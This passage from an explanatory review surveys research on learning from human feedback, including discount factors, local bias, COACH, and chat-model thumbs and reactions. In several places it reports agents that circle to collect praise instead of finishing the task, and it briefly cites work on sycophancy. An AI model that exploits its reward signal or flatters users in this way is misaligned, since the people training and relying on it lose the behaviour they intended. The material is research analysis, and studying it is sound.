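This time, robots with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 did about equally well. Those with 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, reaching the water five times in 19 of 23 cases, compared with 12 of 23 for those with a discount factor of 1. A discount factor of 1 makes little sense in a task without an end, because the sum of future rewards can grow without limit. For discount factors up to 0.9, trainers who gave a higher ratio of praise to criticism now had more successful robots.

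Knox and Stone say that VI-TAMER, in this version of the task, was the first agent known to learn successfully from live human reward while giving substantial weight to the distant future. One earlier project had used a discount factor of 0.99, but its steps lasted only five milliseconds, so reward one second ahead counted for about 13 per cent of its full value.

The two maze experiments used different people at different times, which weakens the comparison between them. A fully myopic robot (discount factor 0) can't tell an episodic task from a continuing one, yet its success rate was lower in the second experiment, though that difference could be due to chance (p = .29). A later experiment gives a cleaner comparison, because Knox and Stone randomly assigned people to an episodic or a continuing version of the same maze. They also added a black pit that counted as a failure and was closer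 to the start than the water. With a discount factor of 0.99, VI-TAMER robots in the continuing version were far more likely to reach the water ten times than those in the episodic version (p < .0001).

### What a myopic agent does not learn

If myopic robots finish the task whether or not it has an end, a designer could use one and ignore future rewards, but the trainer would then have to judge every kind of step. Suppose she says nothing until the robot reaches the water and then gives it +1. A robot with a map and a discount factor of 0.99 can plan the whole route from that one reward. At the start of the 19-move route, the reward is worth 0.83, and any detour lowers its value, so the robot heads straight for the water. A myopic robot learns only that the last move was good and gets no guidance on the other 18.

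Knox and Stone say the trainer of a myopic agent has to micromanage it. Her feedback can teach the agent which move to make in each place but not what the moves are for, so nothing leads it to look for another route if the usual one is blocked.

However, a long horizon does not guarantee that the agent learns the goal. Many trainers in the maze task said they rewarded the moves they would have made themselves. Such feedback describes a route, even if the learner can use information about a destination. Knox and Stone therefore tested what the successful robots from the continuing maze had learned.

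They first placed each robot in ten cells away from the best route and gave it 100 moves to find the water. Robots trained with higher discount factors succeeded more often, and 18 of the 19 trained with 0.99 found the water from all ten cells. The researchers then blocked the best route two cells before the goal, so that the robot had to find a longer way round:

| Discount factor in training | Successful robots tested | Found the water after the route was blocked |
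|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | Not stated | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |

Some of the advantage in the first test may come from experience, because the discount factor may have affected how often robots visited the ten cells during training. Experience doesn't explain the results of the blocked-route test as easily. But more than half of the robots trained with a discount factor of 0.99 failed the blocked-route test, so even a far-sighted robot often learned little beyond the route its trainer had praised.

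### Praise can keep an agent close to where it started

VI-TAMER can recalculate the value of every cell because the maze has only 30. Most tasks have too many states for that, and common methods such as Q-learning mainly update the states that the agent visits or can soon reach. Knox and Stone call this tendency local bias. To study it, they built a variant called aVI-TAMER, which repeatedly simulates 40-move paths from the robot's current cell and updates the values of the cells along the way.

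Knox and Stone compared VI-TAMER and aVI-TAMER in the continuing maze with a discount factor of 0.99. The median VI-TAMER robot first reached the water after 70 moves, while the median aVI-TAMER robot took 250. The aVI-TAMER robots were also much less likely to reach it ten times before training stopped at 450 moves (p = .0001). aVI-TAMER made fewer updates per move, but Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the gap, since four times as many updates would have extended its exhaustive search by less than one move.

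Mostly positive feedback is again the suspected cause. Every value in the program starts at zero. If the trainer's feedback near the start averages +0.5 per move, the estimated value of staying there climbs towards 50. Cells near the water keep their starting value of zero until the program updates them, so they look much worse than they are. The robot stays where it has been praised, which leads to more updates there. The trainer can't correct this by praising moves close to the water, because the robot never goes there.

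Removing the end of the task doesn't solve this problem. A constant surplus of praise is harmless in a continuing task only if it raises the value of every option equally. With local bias, it raises the value of familiar cells and leaves the others at zero. Maps of the learned values support this account, since many distant cells had never been updated. With aVI-TAMER, Knox and Stone found no significant difference in overall success between the continuing maze and the episodic one. Robots in the continuing maze seemed less likely to relapse after a perfect run (four of 11, against seven of nine in the episodic maze), but the samples are too small to be sure.

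In their 2013 paper, Knox and Stone argue that trying to solve this problem with high starting values, which make unvisited cells look attractive, would lead the robot to explore almost everything, including places its trainer had already told it to avoid. She would probably conclude that it wasn't listening. Because her feedback also keeps changing the model, a program that reset its values to a high level after every change would throw away what it had learned, and one that set them high only at the beginning would soon lose the benefit. In the 2015 article, Knox and Stone are more hopeful about a moderate starting value, such as an estimate of the average reward, but they did not test it.

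They also returned to the 19 models from mountain car and removed the end of that task. The learning algorithm has local bias here as well, though the models came from complete journeys to the top and the car sometimes tried random actions. The car performed better than in the episodic version at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by as much as 153 steps per attempt at 0.99. But performance got steadily worse above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9. The best setting, 0.7, beat complete myopia by only 8.4 steps, which could be due to chance.

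In the episodic version of the maze with the black pit, aVI-TAMER did better than VI-TAMER (p = .04 for reaching the water ten times), even though VI-TAMER is better at maximising its reward. Knox and Stone suspect that aVI-TAMER was less likely to find the positive circuits. If so, being worse at maximising reward may have helped it do what the trainer wanted, because the reward did not match the trainer's goal.

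### Cute robots and inserted criticism

A designer could also try to correct the praise before the agent learns from it. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) tested whether a robot's appearance makes its trainers more generous, then sketched a learner that compensates for generosity.

Researchers gave a robot with a mechanical arm a tablet that showed one of two faces. The "cute" face had larger eyes, set lower so that the forehead looked bigger, like a baby's. The plain face had smaller eyes set higher. Fourteen people watched recordings of the robot trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place, and pressed one key for positive feedback and another for negative. They saw two successes and two failures for each face. This was meant to keep the robot's performance from favouring either face.

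Participants rated the cute face 4.0 out of 5 for cuteness on average, and the plain one 2.8. They gave the cute robot 2.65 positive responses for every negative one, and the plain robot 1.71. Half the recordings showed failures, so ratios well above 1 suggest some leniency towards both robots, although even a failed attempt may contain good moves.

The evidence for an effect of cuteness is weak. The difference between the ratios had a p-value of .061 in a one-tailed test, which would be about .12 in a two-tailed test. People also rated whichever robot they saw first more highly, and the gripper stopped working on the second day. Eggers and colleagues describe the effect as statistical in their conclusion, but acknowledge elsewhere that they can't confidently claim one. Their participants also knew they were commenting on recordings, so they had no chance to become stricter when praise failed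 to improve the robot.

The proposed learner, Stochastic TAMER, gives the trainer a score that falls when she praises an action that earns a poor programmed reward. If the score drops below a threshold, the learner starts randomly turning some of her praise into criticism, and does so more often if the score stays low.

Eggers and colleagues tried this in a small grid where the agent must reach a treasure while avoiding holes and a monster. They report three trials with three levels of positive feedback, over ten episodes. When half the feedback was positive, Stochastic TAMER earned more than ordinary TAMER and had its first positive total in the sixth episode. When two thirds was positive, ordinary TAMER never scored above −18, while Stochastic TAMER did but stayed below zero. With ideal feedback, the two performed identically. Three trials are too few to establish how reliable the improvement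 is, and Eggers and colleagues say lack of time limited their testing.

The method also depends on a programmer-defined reward that distinguishes good actions from bad ones, and most trainers are there to replace such a reward. An agent that had one could learn from it directly. TAMER is also myopic, meaning that it does not add up future praise, so a TAMER agent goes round in circles because its model predicts the most praise for the wrong moves. Eggers and colleagues present the method as a way out of positive circuits, but their test bears more on undeserved praise than on the loop beside the goal, where the trainer judged every move correctly.

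### Choosing a remedy

The table applies each remedy to the same example, the robot beside the goal. It assumes the generous trainer and, except for myopia, a discount factor of 0.99.

| Remedy | When the robot finishes | What the designer needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a constant from every reward | If the constant is more than about 0.24 | An estimate of the trainer's generosity | The agent may prefer any ending, including failure |
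| Use a myopic learner | If the discount factor is below about 0.82 | Feedback on every kind of step | The agent learns a route but not the goal |
| Treat the task as continuing | Always | A way to count reward earned after the goal | Local bias can still trap the agent |
| Turn praise into criticism at random | On average, if this happens to more than about 24% of praise | A separate measure of good actions | Deserved praise may change too |

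Subtracting a constant from every reward seems the simplest solution, and Sophie's built-in penalty of 0.04 per step is a mild version of it. But the right amount varies from trainer to trainer, and a trainer's habits may change during a session. Subtracting too much causes the opposite problem. Suppose a designer subtracts 1.5 from every reward in a maze with a pit. Each correct step, which the trainer rewards with +1, now gives the robot −0.5. If the water is ten steps away, the robot's total for reaching it is −5. Jumping into a pit one step away earns −1 from the trainer, or −2.5 after the subtraction, so a robot that doesn't discount future rewards will jump.

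Knox and Stone rejected making all human reward negative. This works when every possible ending is a success, because the agent finishes quickly to avoid further criticism. But the designer would have to know in advance that every ending is a success, and the trainer could no longer decide which endings are good. They also considered giving the agent a positive reward for finishing. If that reward equals what the agent could expect to earn from a fresh start, the result is the same as making the task a continuing one.

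Random criticism corrects the average but makes each response less reliable. If the program reverses a quarter of all praise, the robot beside the goal will on average prefer to finish, but in a short session it might be criticized the first time it finishes. If the program reverses half of the praise or more, praise no longer has a positive value on average, and the robot has little reason to repeat what the trainer liked.

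Knox and Stone recommend that an agent that might have to learn a task with a goal should either be myopic or treat the task as continuing. For practical use in 2015, they favoured myopia because local bias is hard to avoid outside a small maze. They thought far-sighted learning in continuing tasks was the better direction for research, because only a far-sighted agent could find a better way to the goal than its trainer had in mind. They caution that different keys, instructions or tasks might have produced different results.

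## Is praise a reward to collect or a comment on what was done?

A robot walks in circles for praise only if its learning rule treats praise as a reward to collect. Knox and Stone kept that assumption in their far-sighted learners and changed how the task ended. Other researchers have questioned the assumption. If praise is only a comment on the last action, the agent gains nothing by receiving it again, so it has no particular reason to repeat a loop of praised actions.

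### Three meanings of "good"

Suppose a dog is learning to reach the house. It can run across the flower bed, take a detour around the garden or follow the direct path. It takes the detour, and its owner says "good".

A dog may treat praise as a reward and look for the behaviour that brings the most of it in total, as Sophie's Q-learning rule does. Its owner must then keep praising the behaviour for as long as she wants it, and make sure that no roundabout route earns more praise. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) give the example of a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to collect his praise, she has no reason to share once he has left, but if she takes the praise as information that sharing is worthwhile, she can carry on without him.

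The word may instead label the detour as the right thing to do. A learner that reads it this way uses labels as evidence about what the owner wants, as SABL and Advise do, rather than trying to earn them. The owner should then give the same verdict whenever the dog does the same thing in the same place, whatever it did yesterday.

"Good" can also mean "better than I expected from you". If the dog used to trample the flowers, the detour is an improvement and deserves praise. Once the dog takes the detour every day, the owner has no reason to comment on it. If the dog later learns the direct path, the same detour deserves criticism.

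| | Reward to collect | Label for the action | Comparison with usual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner does with praise | Seeks the most praise over time | Becomes more confident that this is the action the trainer wants | Makes the action more likely than it was |
| Later feedback on the same action | The same payment for as long as the behaviour should last | The same verdict, or none once the agent has learned | Fades to nothing, then turns to criticism when the agent can do better |
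| What silence means | A payment of zero | Nothing, or whatever the trainer's habits suggest | "About as good as usual" |

When a task consists of a single choice, the first two meanings lead to the same behaviour. A dog that has to press one lever will press it whether it treats praise as a reward or as a comment on what it did. To tell the two apart, researchers need a task with several steps in which the learner can go back and collect the same praise again.

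### A path with a loop in it

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people to train virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left, and the house is at the top right. Four garden tiles fill the bottom right corner, and the dog has to avoid them by walking up twice and then right twice.

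A teacher who labels each step correctly creates a loop in which the dog gets more praise than criticism. The dog can walk up, up and right along the path, then down twice through the garden and left to where it started. Four of these six steps deserve praise, since leaving the garden is also correct, and two deserve criticism. If praise is +1 and criticism is −1, each lap adds up to +2. A learner that treats feedback as labels will still go to the house, but one that maximizes reward will keep walking in circles if it gives future reward enough weight. People who intend their feedback as reward should therefore avoid such loops by praising the early steps less or punishing the steps through the garden more.

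In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 different dogs make one move each, covering every possible move on the grid. The participants responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats, which Ho and colleagues coded from −1 to +1. The six-step loop earned +1.20 on average.

Ho and colleagues asked participants what a dog would prefer, to check whether they had doubted that it would put up with two scoldings for the sake of later praise. Of the 39 participants, 35 thought a dog would choose two scoldings followed by four praises over no feedback. When the researchers counted the longer loops only if a participant's own answers implied that a dog would want to repeat them, 36 of the 39 had still created at least one loop.

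These people's average response across all 24 moves was −0.03, almost exactly neutral. A trainer can therefore create a positive circuit without any positivity bias, just by giving accurate labels.

### How many people gave labels?

Ho and colleagues grouped the participants by the pattern of their responses. Fifteen praised correct moves and criticised incorrect ones, as the label reading predicts. Another 16 judged the tile instead of the move. They praised a dog for stepping onto the path even if it was walking away from the house. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups.

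Ho's earlier thesis on the same experiment, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback* (2015), used a different measure of similarity and found groups of 17, 17 and five. Only one participant gave feedback that seemed planned for a reward-maximising learner.

The evidence against the wage reading is stronger than the evidence for strict labels, because nearly everyone created loops but fewer than half labelled each move as right or wrong for reaching the house. Of the 16 people who judged tiles, 11 had mentioned the house when describing the goal beforehand, so most had understood the task. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson. A learner that takes every "good" to mean that the move was right for reaching the house would misunderstand them, because they also praised moves in the wrong direction.

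Loops were about as common with physical feedback as with verbal feedback. In a follow-up with 80 people, half used a scale of only physical consequences, from a shock to a biscuit, and half used one of only words, from harsh scolding to strong praise. Loops appeared in the responses of 36 of the 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the verbal one. People apparently used physical consequences, as well as words, to communicate.

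### Praise for a dog that already knows the way

The first experiment used a new dog for every move, so it could not show whether teachers change their feedback as a pupil improves. In the next, 37 people trained a single dog for eight "days". Its behaviour followed a script and improved regardless of their feedback. It walked the route perfectly on days six and seven, then made the six-step loop on the last day.

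By then, the participants had reduced their praise for the correct steps before the house, but it still averaged about 0.65 out of 1. The loop earned +0.67.

Ho and colleagues then gave 41 people a longer version, in which the dog walked perfectly for seven days before it made the loop. Praise for the same early steps fell further, to about 0.43, and the loop's average of +0.19 was no longer distinguishable from zero. But according to Ho's thesis, 21 of the teachers still gave the loop a positive total. Only 17 showed a statistically significant decline in praise during the perfect days, and three of those stopped praising completely.

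A teacher who gives fixed labels should praise the seventh perfect day as much as the first, while one who comments only on improvement should give almost no praise by then. The averages lie between these predictions, and they combine people who tapered their praise with people who did not. Boredom could also explain some of the decline, because the slider started at "doing nothing" and leaving it there took the least effort.

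Experience training dogs may affect how people give feedback. The thesis measured how steadily each teacher's feedback declined from day to day, on a scale where −1 is a perfectly steady decline. The 16 people who had trained dogs averaged −0.74, and the other 25 averaged −0.25. Dog trainers often reduce treats once an animal has learned a skill, which could explain the difference. But Ho tested many personal characteristics, and neither owning a dog nor being a parent showed a similar effect, so the result could be a coincidence.

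### When the learner exploits its teacher

Because a scripted dog can't take advantage of its teacher, Ho and colleagues built six learners for the last set of experiments that responded to feedback as it arrived. Four tried to maximise reward, two by trial and error and two by planning with a map of the grid. One of each pair started with optimistic estimates of what it had not yet tried. The other two inferred which behaviour the teacher wanted, one from 2,592 possible policies and one from a narrower set of 398.

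Learners that treat feedback as reward and learners that read it as labels could both learn the task from suitable feedback. A simulated teacher who designed her feedback as an incentive trained all six learners, while one who used feedback to label actions was effective mainly with the two that read it as labels.

Human teachers got results like those of the simulated labeller. In the first of these experiments, 180 people each trained one learner for ten days. All six kinds of learner came to stay on the path, but only the two label learners reliably went into the house. The others kept going back for the praise along the way. The teachers did not respond by praising the early steps less. They gave the planning learners slightly more praise than the trial-and-error learners, even though the planners were better at exploiting it.

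Two more experiments with 180 people each gave broadly the same result. One removed the learners' random moves, which might have hidden what the learners were doing. The other replaced the dog with a four-year-old called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without tracking mud across a white carpet.

Ho's thesis came to a different conclusion about an earlier experiment without random moves. It found that teachers of reward-maximising dogs reduced their praise for the early steps, and several teachers said they had realised the dog was trying to get more rewards. But the analysis included only teachers whose dog had completed at least one perfect day, and it lined up their feedback around that day. This excluded about half of the people with reward-maximising dogs, presumably including many who never adapted. The 2019 analysis covered everyone and found no such reduction. Some people probably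 do notice that a learner is exploiting them and change their feedback, but too few for a designer to rely on it.

The thesis also shows that reward-maximising learners don't always fail. In that experiment, 26 of the 30 ordinary Q-learners had at least one perfect day, as did two of another 30 that started with optimistic estimates. An ordinary Q-learner without random moves tends to repeat the first thing that earns a reward, so it may never discover the loop. Ho and colleagues conclude that people generally found an algorithm harder to train the better it was at maximising reward.

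None of this proves that people intend to communicate. They may want to give incentives but be bad at designing them, since a good scheme requires the teacher to foresee every loop. They watched the dog walk a loop and didn't fix it, which is evidence against this explanation, but they may have seen the problem without understanding its cause. The distinction matters less to a designer, because human feedback will mislead a reward-maximising learner either way.

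Research on how people receive punishment supports the communication account. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. However, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that people may combine incentives and messages, and that praise probably works as a sign of approval partly because it is pleasant.

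### The same step after different histories

SABL, Advise and the label learners in Ho's experiments all assume that feedback depends only on the action and the situation. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with another virtual dog. People on Mechanical Turk had to teach it to reach a yellow tile as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. They were told beforehand that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw an example of each.

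Each participant trained one dog for three rounds, giving feedback after every step on a slider coded from −50 to +50. The dog followed a script. In the first two rounds it behaved badly, alright or well, depending on the participant's group. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the alright route. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback on the first step of that round, which was identical in all three groups.

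If people judge the step the same way regardless of how the dog behaved before, the three groups should respond alike. A strict teacher, for example, would criticise the step in all three groups because it is not on the shortest route. If people compare the step with the dog's usual behaviour, they should praise it after bad behaviour, give almost no feedback after alright behaviour, and criticise it after good behaviour.

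| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Strict label | Comparison with usual behaviour | Average feedback | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Criticism | Praise | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | Criticism | About zero | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Criticism | Criticism | −10.8 | −18 |

Feedback after bad behaviour differed significantly from feedback in each of the other groups (p < .01). One group praised the same step that the others criticised, so a fixed label can't explain the results. Tiredness can't explain them either, because a tired trainer would say less but have no reason to switch from praise to criticism.

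The comparison account does not fit the results perfectly, because a dog that does alright for the third time is behaving as usual, yet it received the most criticism. The difference between the alright and good groups was not significant, so their order may be chance, but the alright group's average of −18.3 was clearly below zero. These teachers may have expected the dog to improve and criticised it for standing still, in which case they were comparing it with how good it should have been by then rather than with its past behaviour.

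MacGlashan and colleagues do not state how many people took part, but the averages, spreads and test results they report suggest roughly 15 to 20 in each group. Participants also heard a description of their dog before they saw it move, so the words "bad" and "good" may account for part of the difference. The experiment covers only three rounds, so it shows that feedback can switch between positive and negative, but not how it develops over long training.

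### Advantage and COACH

Reinforcement learning already has a quantity that measures improvement over usual behaviour. It is called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, as before, and V(s) is the average value of the actions available in that state, weighted by how often the agent's current policy chooses each one. The advantage is therefore positive for an action that is better than what the agent would do on average, and negative for one that is worse.

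Suppose the dog's owner values the route across the flower bed at 2, the detour at 6 and the direct path at 10.

| How often the dog takes the flower bed, the detour and the direct path | V | Advantage of the detour | Advantage of the direct path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 3.2 | +2.8 | +6.8 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 6 | 0 | +4 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 8.8 | −2.8 | +1.2 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 10 | −4 | 0 |

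MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the advantage matches three strategies from animal training. Trainers gradually withdraw praise for a good action as it becomes normal, just as the advantage of the direct path falls to zero. They give more feedback for larger improvements, just as the direct path has a larger advantage than the detour for the untrained dog. They also praise a mediocre action while it is progress and criticise it later, just as the detour's advantage is positive at first and then becomes negative.

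When feedback is treated as an advantage, zero means that the action was about as good as usual and nothing needs to change. A satisfied owner can therefore stop responding without weakening what the dog has learned, which is not possible under Sophie's Q-learning rule.

To make use of this, MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. An ordinary actor-critic learner has two parts. The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates their value and calculates after each step how much better or worse things went than expected, which on average equals the advantage. In COACH the human trainer replaces the critic. The basic update is:

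Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, π(s, a) is the probability of choosing the action, f is the trainer's feedback and α is the learning rate. The gradient, ∇π, is the direction in which changing θ raises this probability fastest. Praise moves θ in that direction, and criticism moves it the opposite way. Dividing by the probability gives rare actions bigger updates because they have fewer chances to receive feedback.

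For example, the untrained dog from the first row could have a preference score for each route that determines how often it chooses that route. If it takes the detour and earns +1, one update with a learning rate of 0.5 raises the detour's probability from 10 to about 20 per cent and lowers the flower bed's from 80 to 68. The direct path's probability rises from 10 to 12. If the owner says nothing, f is zero and all three probabilities stay the same.

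### What convergence requires

MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small adjustment can improve, though a very different policy may be better. The result follows from an established theorem about this kind of update. It requires the trainer's feedback, averaged over many responses, to equal the action's long-run value under the agent's current policy, minus an amount that depends only on the state. The advantage satisfies this condition because the amount it subtracts, V(s), is the same for every action in a state.

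A trainer's general leniency can also satisfy this condition. If an owner adds 0.5 to her feedback on all three routes, the extra praise strengthens whichever route the dog takes, but these effects cancel out over many attempts. Her generosity then adds noise to the learning without favouring any route. The effects no longer cancel out if she is more generous about some actions than others.

The rest of the condition is hard to meet. The trainer would have to judge long-run consequences in the right proportions and know how likely the agent is to choose each action. MacGlashan and colleagues note that she would need to look inside the learner to know these probabilities, and in practice can only estimate its policy from its behavior. People may be fairly good at this. Ho and colleagues' participants rated their dog's ability after every day of the eight-day experiment, and their ratings had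 an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. Their ratings of its day-to-day improvement were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44.

The slider experiment shows that the sign of people's feedback can depend on the agent's policy. It doesn't show that the feedback is proportional to the advantage, and the −18.3 for an unchanged dog suggests that it isn't. The convergence result therefore guarantees success only with an ideal trainer.

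### A robot with a ball and a cylinder

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it could move forwards or backwards, turn either way or do nothing. The trainer held a Nintendo Wii controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1, and taught it five behaviours:

- go to a pink ball;
- approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near;
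- back away from a near ball and turn away from a distant one;
- travel back and forth between the ball and a cylinder; and
- go to the cylinder.

Like TAMER, the program allowed for the trainer's reaction time. It applied feedback to what the robot had done about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the decisions before that. For feedback of +1 or −1, a decision one second further back counted for about a fifth as much, but for +4, even a decision a minute further back kept more than 80 per cent of its weight.

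Using a technique called luring, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed the +4 button to reinforce the whole trip. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the first three but failed at travelling back and forth and at going to the cylinder. It also tended to forget earlier lessons when the trainer taught it something new. In one test, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach TAMER to stay still whenever it saw the ball, and then to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both in view, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this once, the robot drove forward.

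TAMER learns to predict the size of the trainer's feedback. Suppose it predicts 3.5 for staying and 3 for moving forward, and each update closes 30 per cent of the gap between prediction and feedback. A reward of +1 for staying lowers that prediction to 2.75, below the prediction for moving forward. Mild praise acts as criticism here because it is weaker than the trainer's earlier praise. In COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the action, so a trainer who tapers her praise would do better with COACH than with TAMER.

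The comparison doesn't show that reading feedback as advantage caused all of COACH's success. TAMER had no equivalent of the long-memory +4 button, and MacGlashan and colleagues say they expected it to fail at luring for that reason. The trainer, a co-author of the paper, deliberately used strategies that suit COACH. The researchers did not test SABL, Advise or an ordinary reward-maximising learner on the robot, and they describe the results as qualitative. The convergence result also does not cover the variant of the update that the robot used.

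### When the learner assumes the wrong meaning

A learner built for one kind of feedback will often receive another. How much harm this does depends on the combination.

COACH can learn from a strict labeller. If an owner always gives +1 for the direct path and −1 for the other two routes, the direct path becomes steadily more likely, even though her praise never fades. COACH can fail with teachers like the 16 who judged tiles. If the owner praises the detour and the direct path equally because both avoid the flowers, her feedback on average doesn't move COACH toward one over the other, and it may settle on the detour by chance. An owner who compared each day with the last would grow stricter and push the dog to improve, but this owner's standard stays the same.

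Constant praise can also make a habit hard to change. In the variant that ran on the TurtleBot, each reward adds directly to an action's preference score, no matter how often the robot already chooses that action. If a trainer gives 30 unnecessary rewards for a skill the robot has mastered, she may later need about 30 criticisms to cancel them. Such excess praise is quite likely, since many of Ho and colleagues' participants were still praising their dog generously after a week of perfect performance.

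A label learner has trouble with the opposite kind of trainer. Suppose an owner praises the detour five times while her dog is learning to stay out of the flower bed. If Advise assumes that feedback is right 80 per cent of the time, it then puts the probability that the detour is a good action at 99.9 per cent. When she starts to want the direct path and criticises the detour, her first criticism lowers that probability only to 99.6 per cent, and it takes five to bring it down to 50. Advise treats her criticisms as mistakes, although her standard has changed. She can still correct the dog if she persists, but after it ignores four criticisms in a row she may think it can't learn.

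If a trainer always labels an action the same way, a reward-maximising learner can exploit this by repeating a loop of actions that earns praise. If the trainer instead praises an action less once the learner has mastered it, the learner may treat the fading praise as a drop in reward and abandon the action for an alternative that now seems more rewarding.

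## What do thumbs up and thumbs down say about a chat model's answers?

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT usually shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers. A developer can encode the clicks as +1 and −1, like the green and red boxes in Sophie's Kitchen. But Sophie's players gave feedback often and could watch the robot change. A chat user rates few answers, if any, and the model doesn't learn from her clicks during the conversation, so she can't gradually praise it less as it improves or see when it has learned the wrong thing from her criticism.

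### How a reaction becomes a reward

Besides clicks, developers can use people's next messages, such as "thanks, that works" or "no, I meant the other file". Another language model turns each message into a score. The program in *Learning through Discernment*, for example, gives 100 for an answer that was exactly right, 80 for an acceptable one, 20 for one that needs adjusting and 0 for a wrong one. The latest version of the program ignores thanks that are only for effort.

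A reaction covers only an answer the model has already given, but training needs ratings for new answers. Developers therefore often fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how a user would react to any answer. During training, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chat model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the program makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Unlike TAMER's model of a single trainer, a reward model combines reactions from many users who may want different things.

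In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 8,547 positive and 8,559 negative reactions from users of a Chinese AI assistant. They then tested it on 2,000 other answers, half with positive reactions and half with negative ones. It correctly predicted 82 per cent of the positive reactions and 72 per cent of the negative ones. General-purpose models without this training predicted positive reactions much more often. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of them, identified 89 per cent of the positive cases but only 62 per cent of the negative ones, and DeepSeek V3 identified almost every positive case but only 12 per cent of the negative ones. All 26 models that Hong and colleagues tested erred towards predicting a positive reaction. A developer who uses such a model in place of real users therefore loses much of the users' criticism before training starts.

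### How often users react

Users very rarely click these buttons. In 40,000 conversations with the Chinese assistant, Hong and colleagues counted 65 thumbs-down clicks, about one for every 600 conversations. In the same conversations, users repeated a request 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times, so a dissatisfied user seems far more likely to ask again than to click a button. But asking again is a less certain sign of dissatisfaction, because someone who repeats a request for a poem may just want a second poem.

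Written feedback is more common. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models. They found feedback in 77 of them, 101 cases in all:

| What the user did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for clarification | 24 |
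| Pointed out an error and how to fix it | 18 |
| Pointed out an error without a correction | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | 9 |

They then used a language model to extract feedback from the whole collection. It found about 174,000 pieces, roughly 15 negative for every positive. The ratio is only approximate, because fewer than half of the pieces the model found in the hand-checked conversations matched the human annotations, although it never confused praise with criticism there.

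This is the opposite of the positivity bias in Sophie's Kitchen. Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain that correcting a model may get the user a better answer, while thanking it has little practical use. Players in Sophie's Kitchen had a practical reason to praise the robot, because praise was one of their two ways to teach it.

The size of the imbalance also depends on what counts as negative feedback. Four of the five categories count as negative, including requests for clarification, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues place between praise and criticism. If we count only the cases in which a user said that something was wrong, the imbalance is much smaller, with criticism outnumbering praise by 31 to 9.

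Feedback seems to become more frequent as a conversation goes on. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations. In WildChat, a collection of everyday chats with GPT models, 30 of 34 users gave feedback in their second message. In the LMSYS conversations, 43 of 74 did. Neither figure is a good estimate for chat users in general. The LMSYS sample included only conversations in which Don-Yehiya's team had already found feedback. All 108 conversations also had at least two user messages, so people who left after one answer, whether pleased or not, weren't counted.

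In a sample of 2,000 user complaints, Hong and colleagues found that more than 83 per cent of conversations ended immediately after the assistant replied badly to the complaint. A learner that treated silence as approval would count those conversations in the model's favour.

Users who stay don't always show their dissatisfaction either. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) compared what people wrote with their own reports of whether they were dissatisfied. In English conversations, 17.8 per cent of the labels reported dissatisfaction. On a scale where guessing would score 17.8 per cent and perfect detection 100, the best programs for detecting dissatisfaction from the text reached up to about 33. Users' wording gives some evidence of how they feel, but most of their dissatisfaction is hard to detect from it.

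### What people criticise and what they praise

Hong and colleagues also classified the likely reasons for 1,000 negative and 1,000 positive reactions. The table leaves out two rare kinds of complaint.

| Reason for a negative reaction | Share | Reason for a positive reaction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too long or repetitive | 34.3% | Accurate answer | 17.4% |
| Task left incomplete | 24.8% | Depth of knowledge | 15.4% |
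| Misunderstood request | 11.5% | Comprehensive detail | 13.7% |
| Factual error | 11.0% | Solved a problem | 12.6% |
| Unreliable information | 10.1% | Practical guidance | 12.1% |
| Ignored instructions or format | 2.8% | Creative writing | 11.6% |
| Wrong emotional tone | 2.0% | Completed the task | 9.0% |
| Refusal or safety problem | 0.9% | Empathy | 8.2% |

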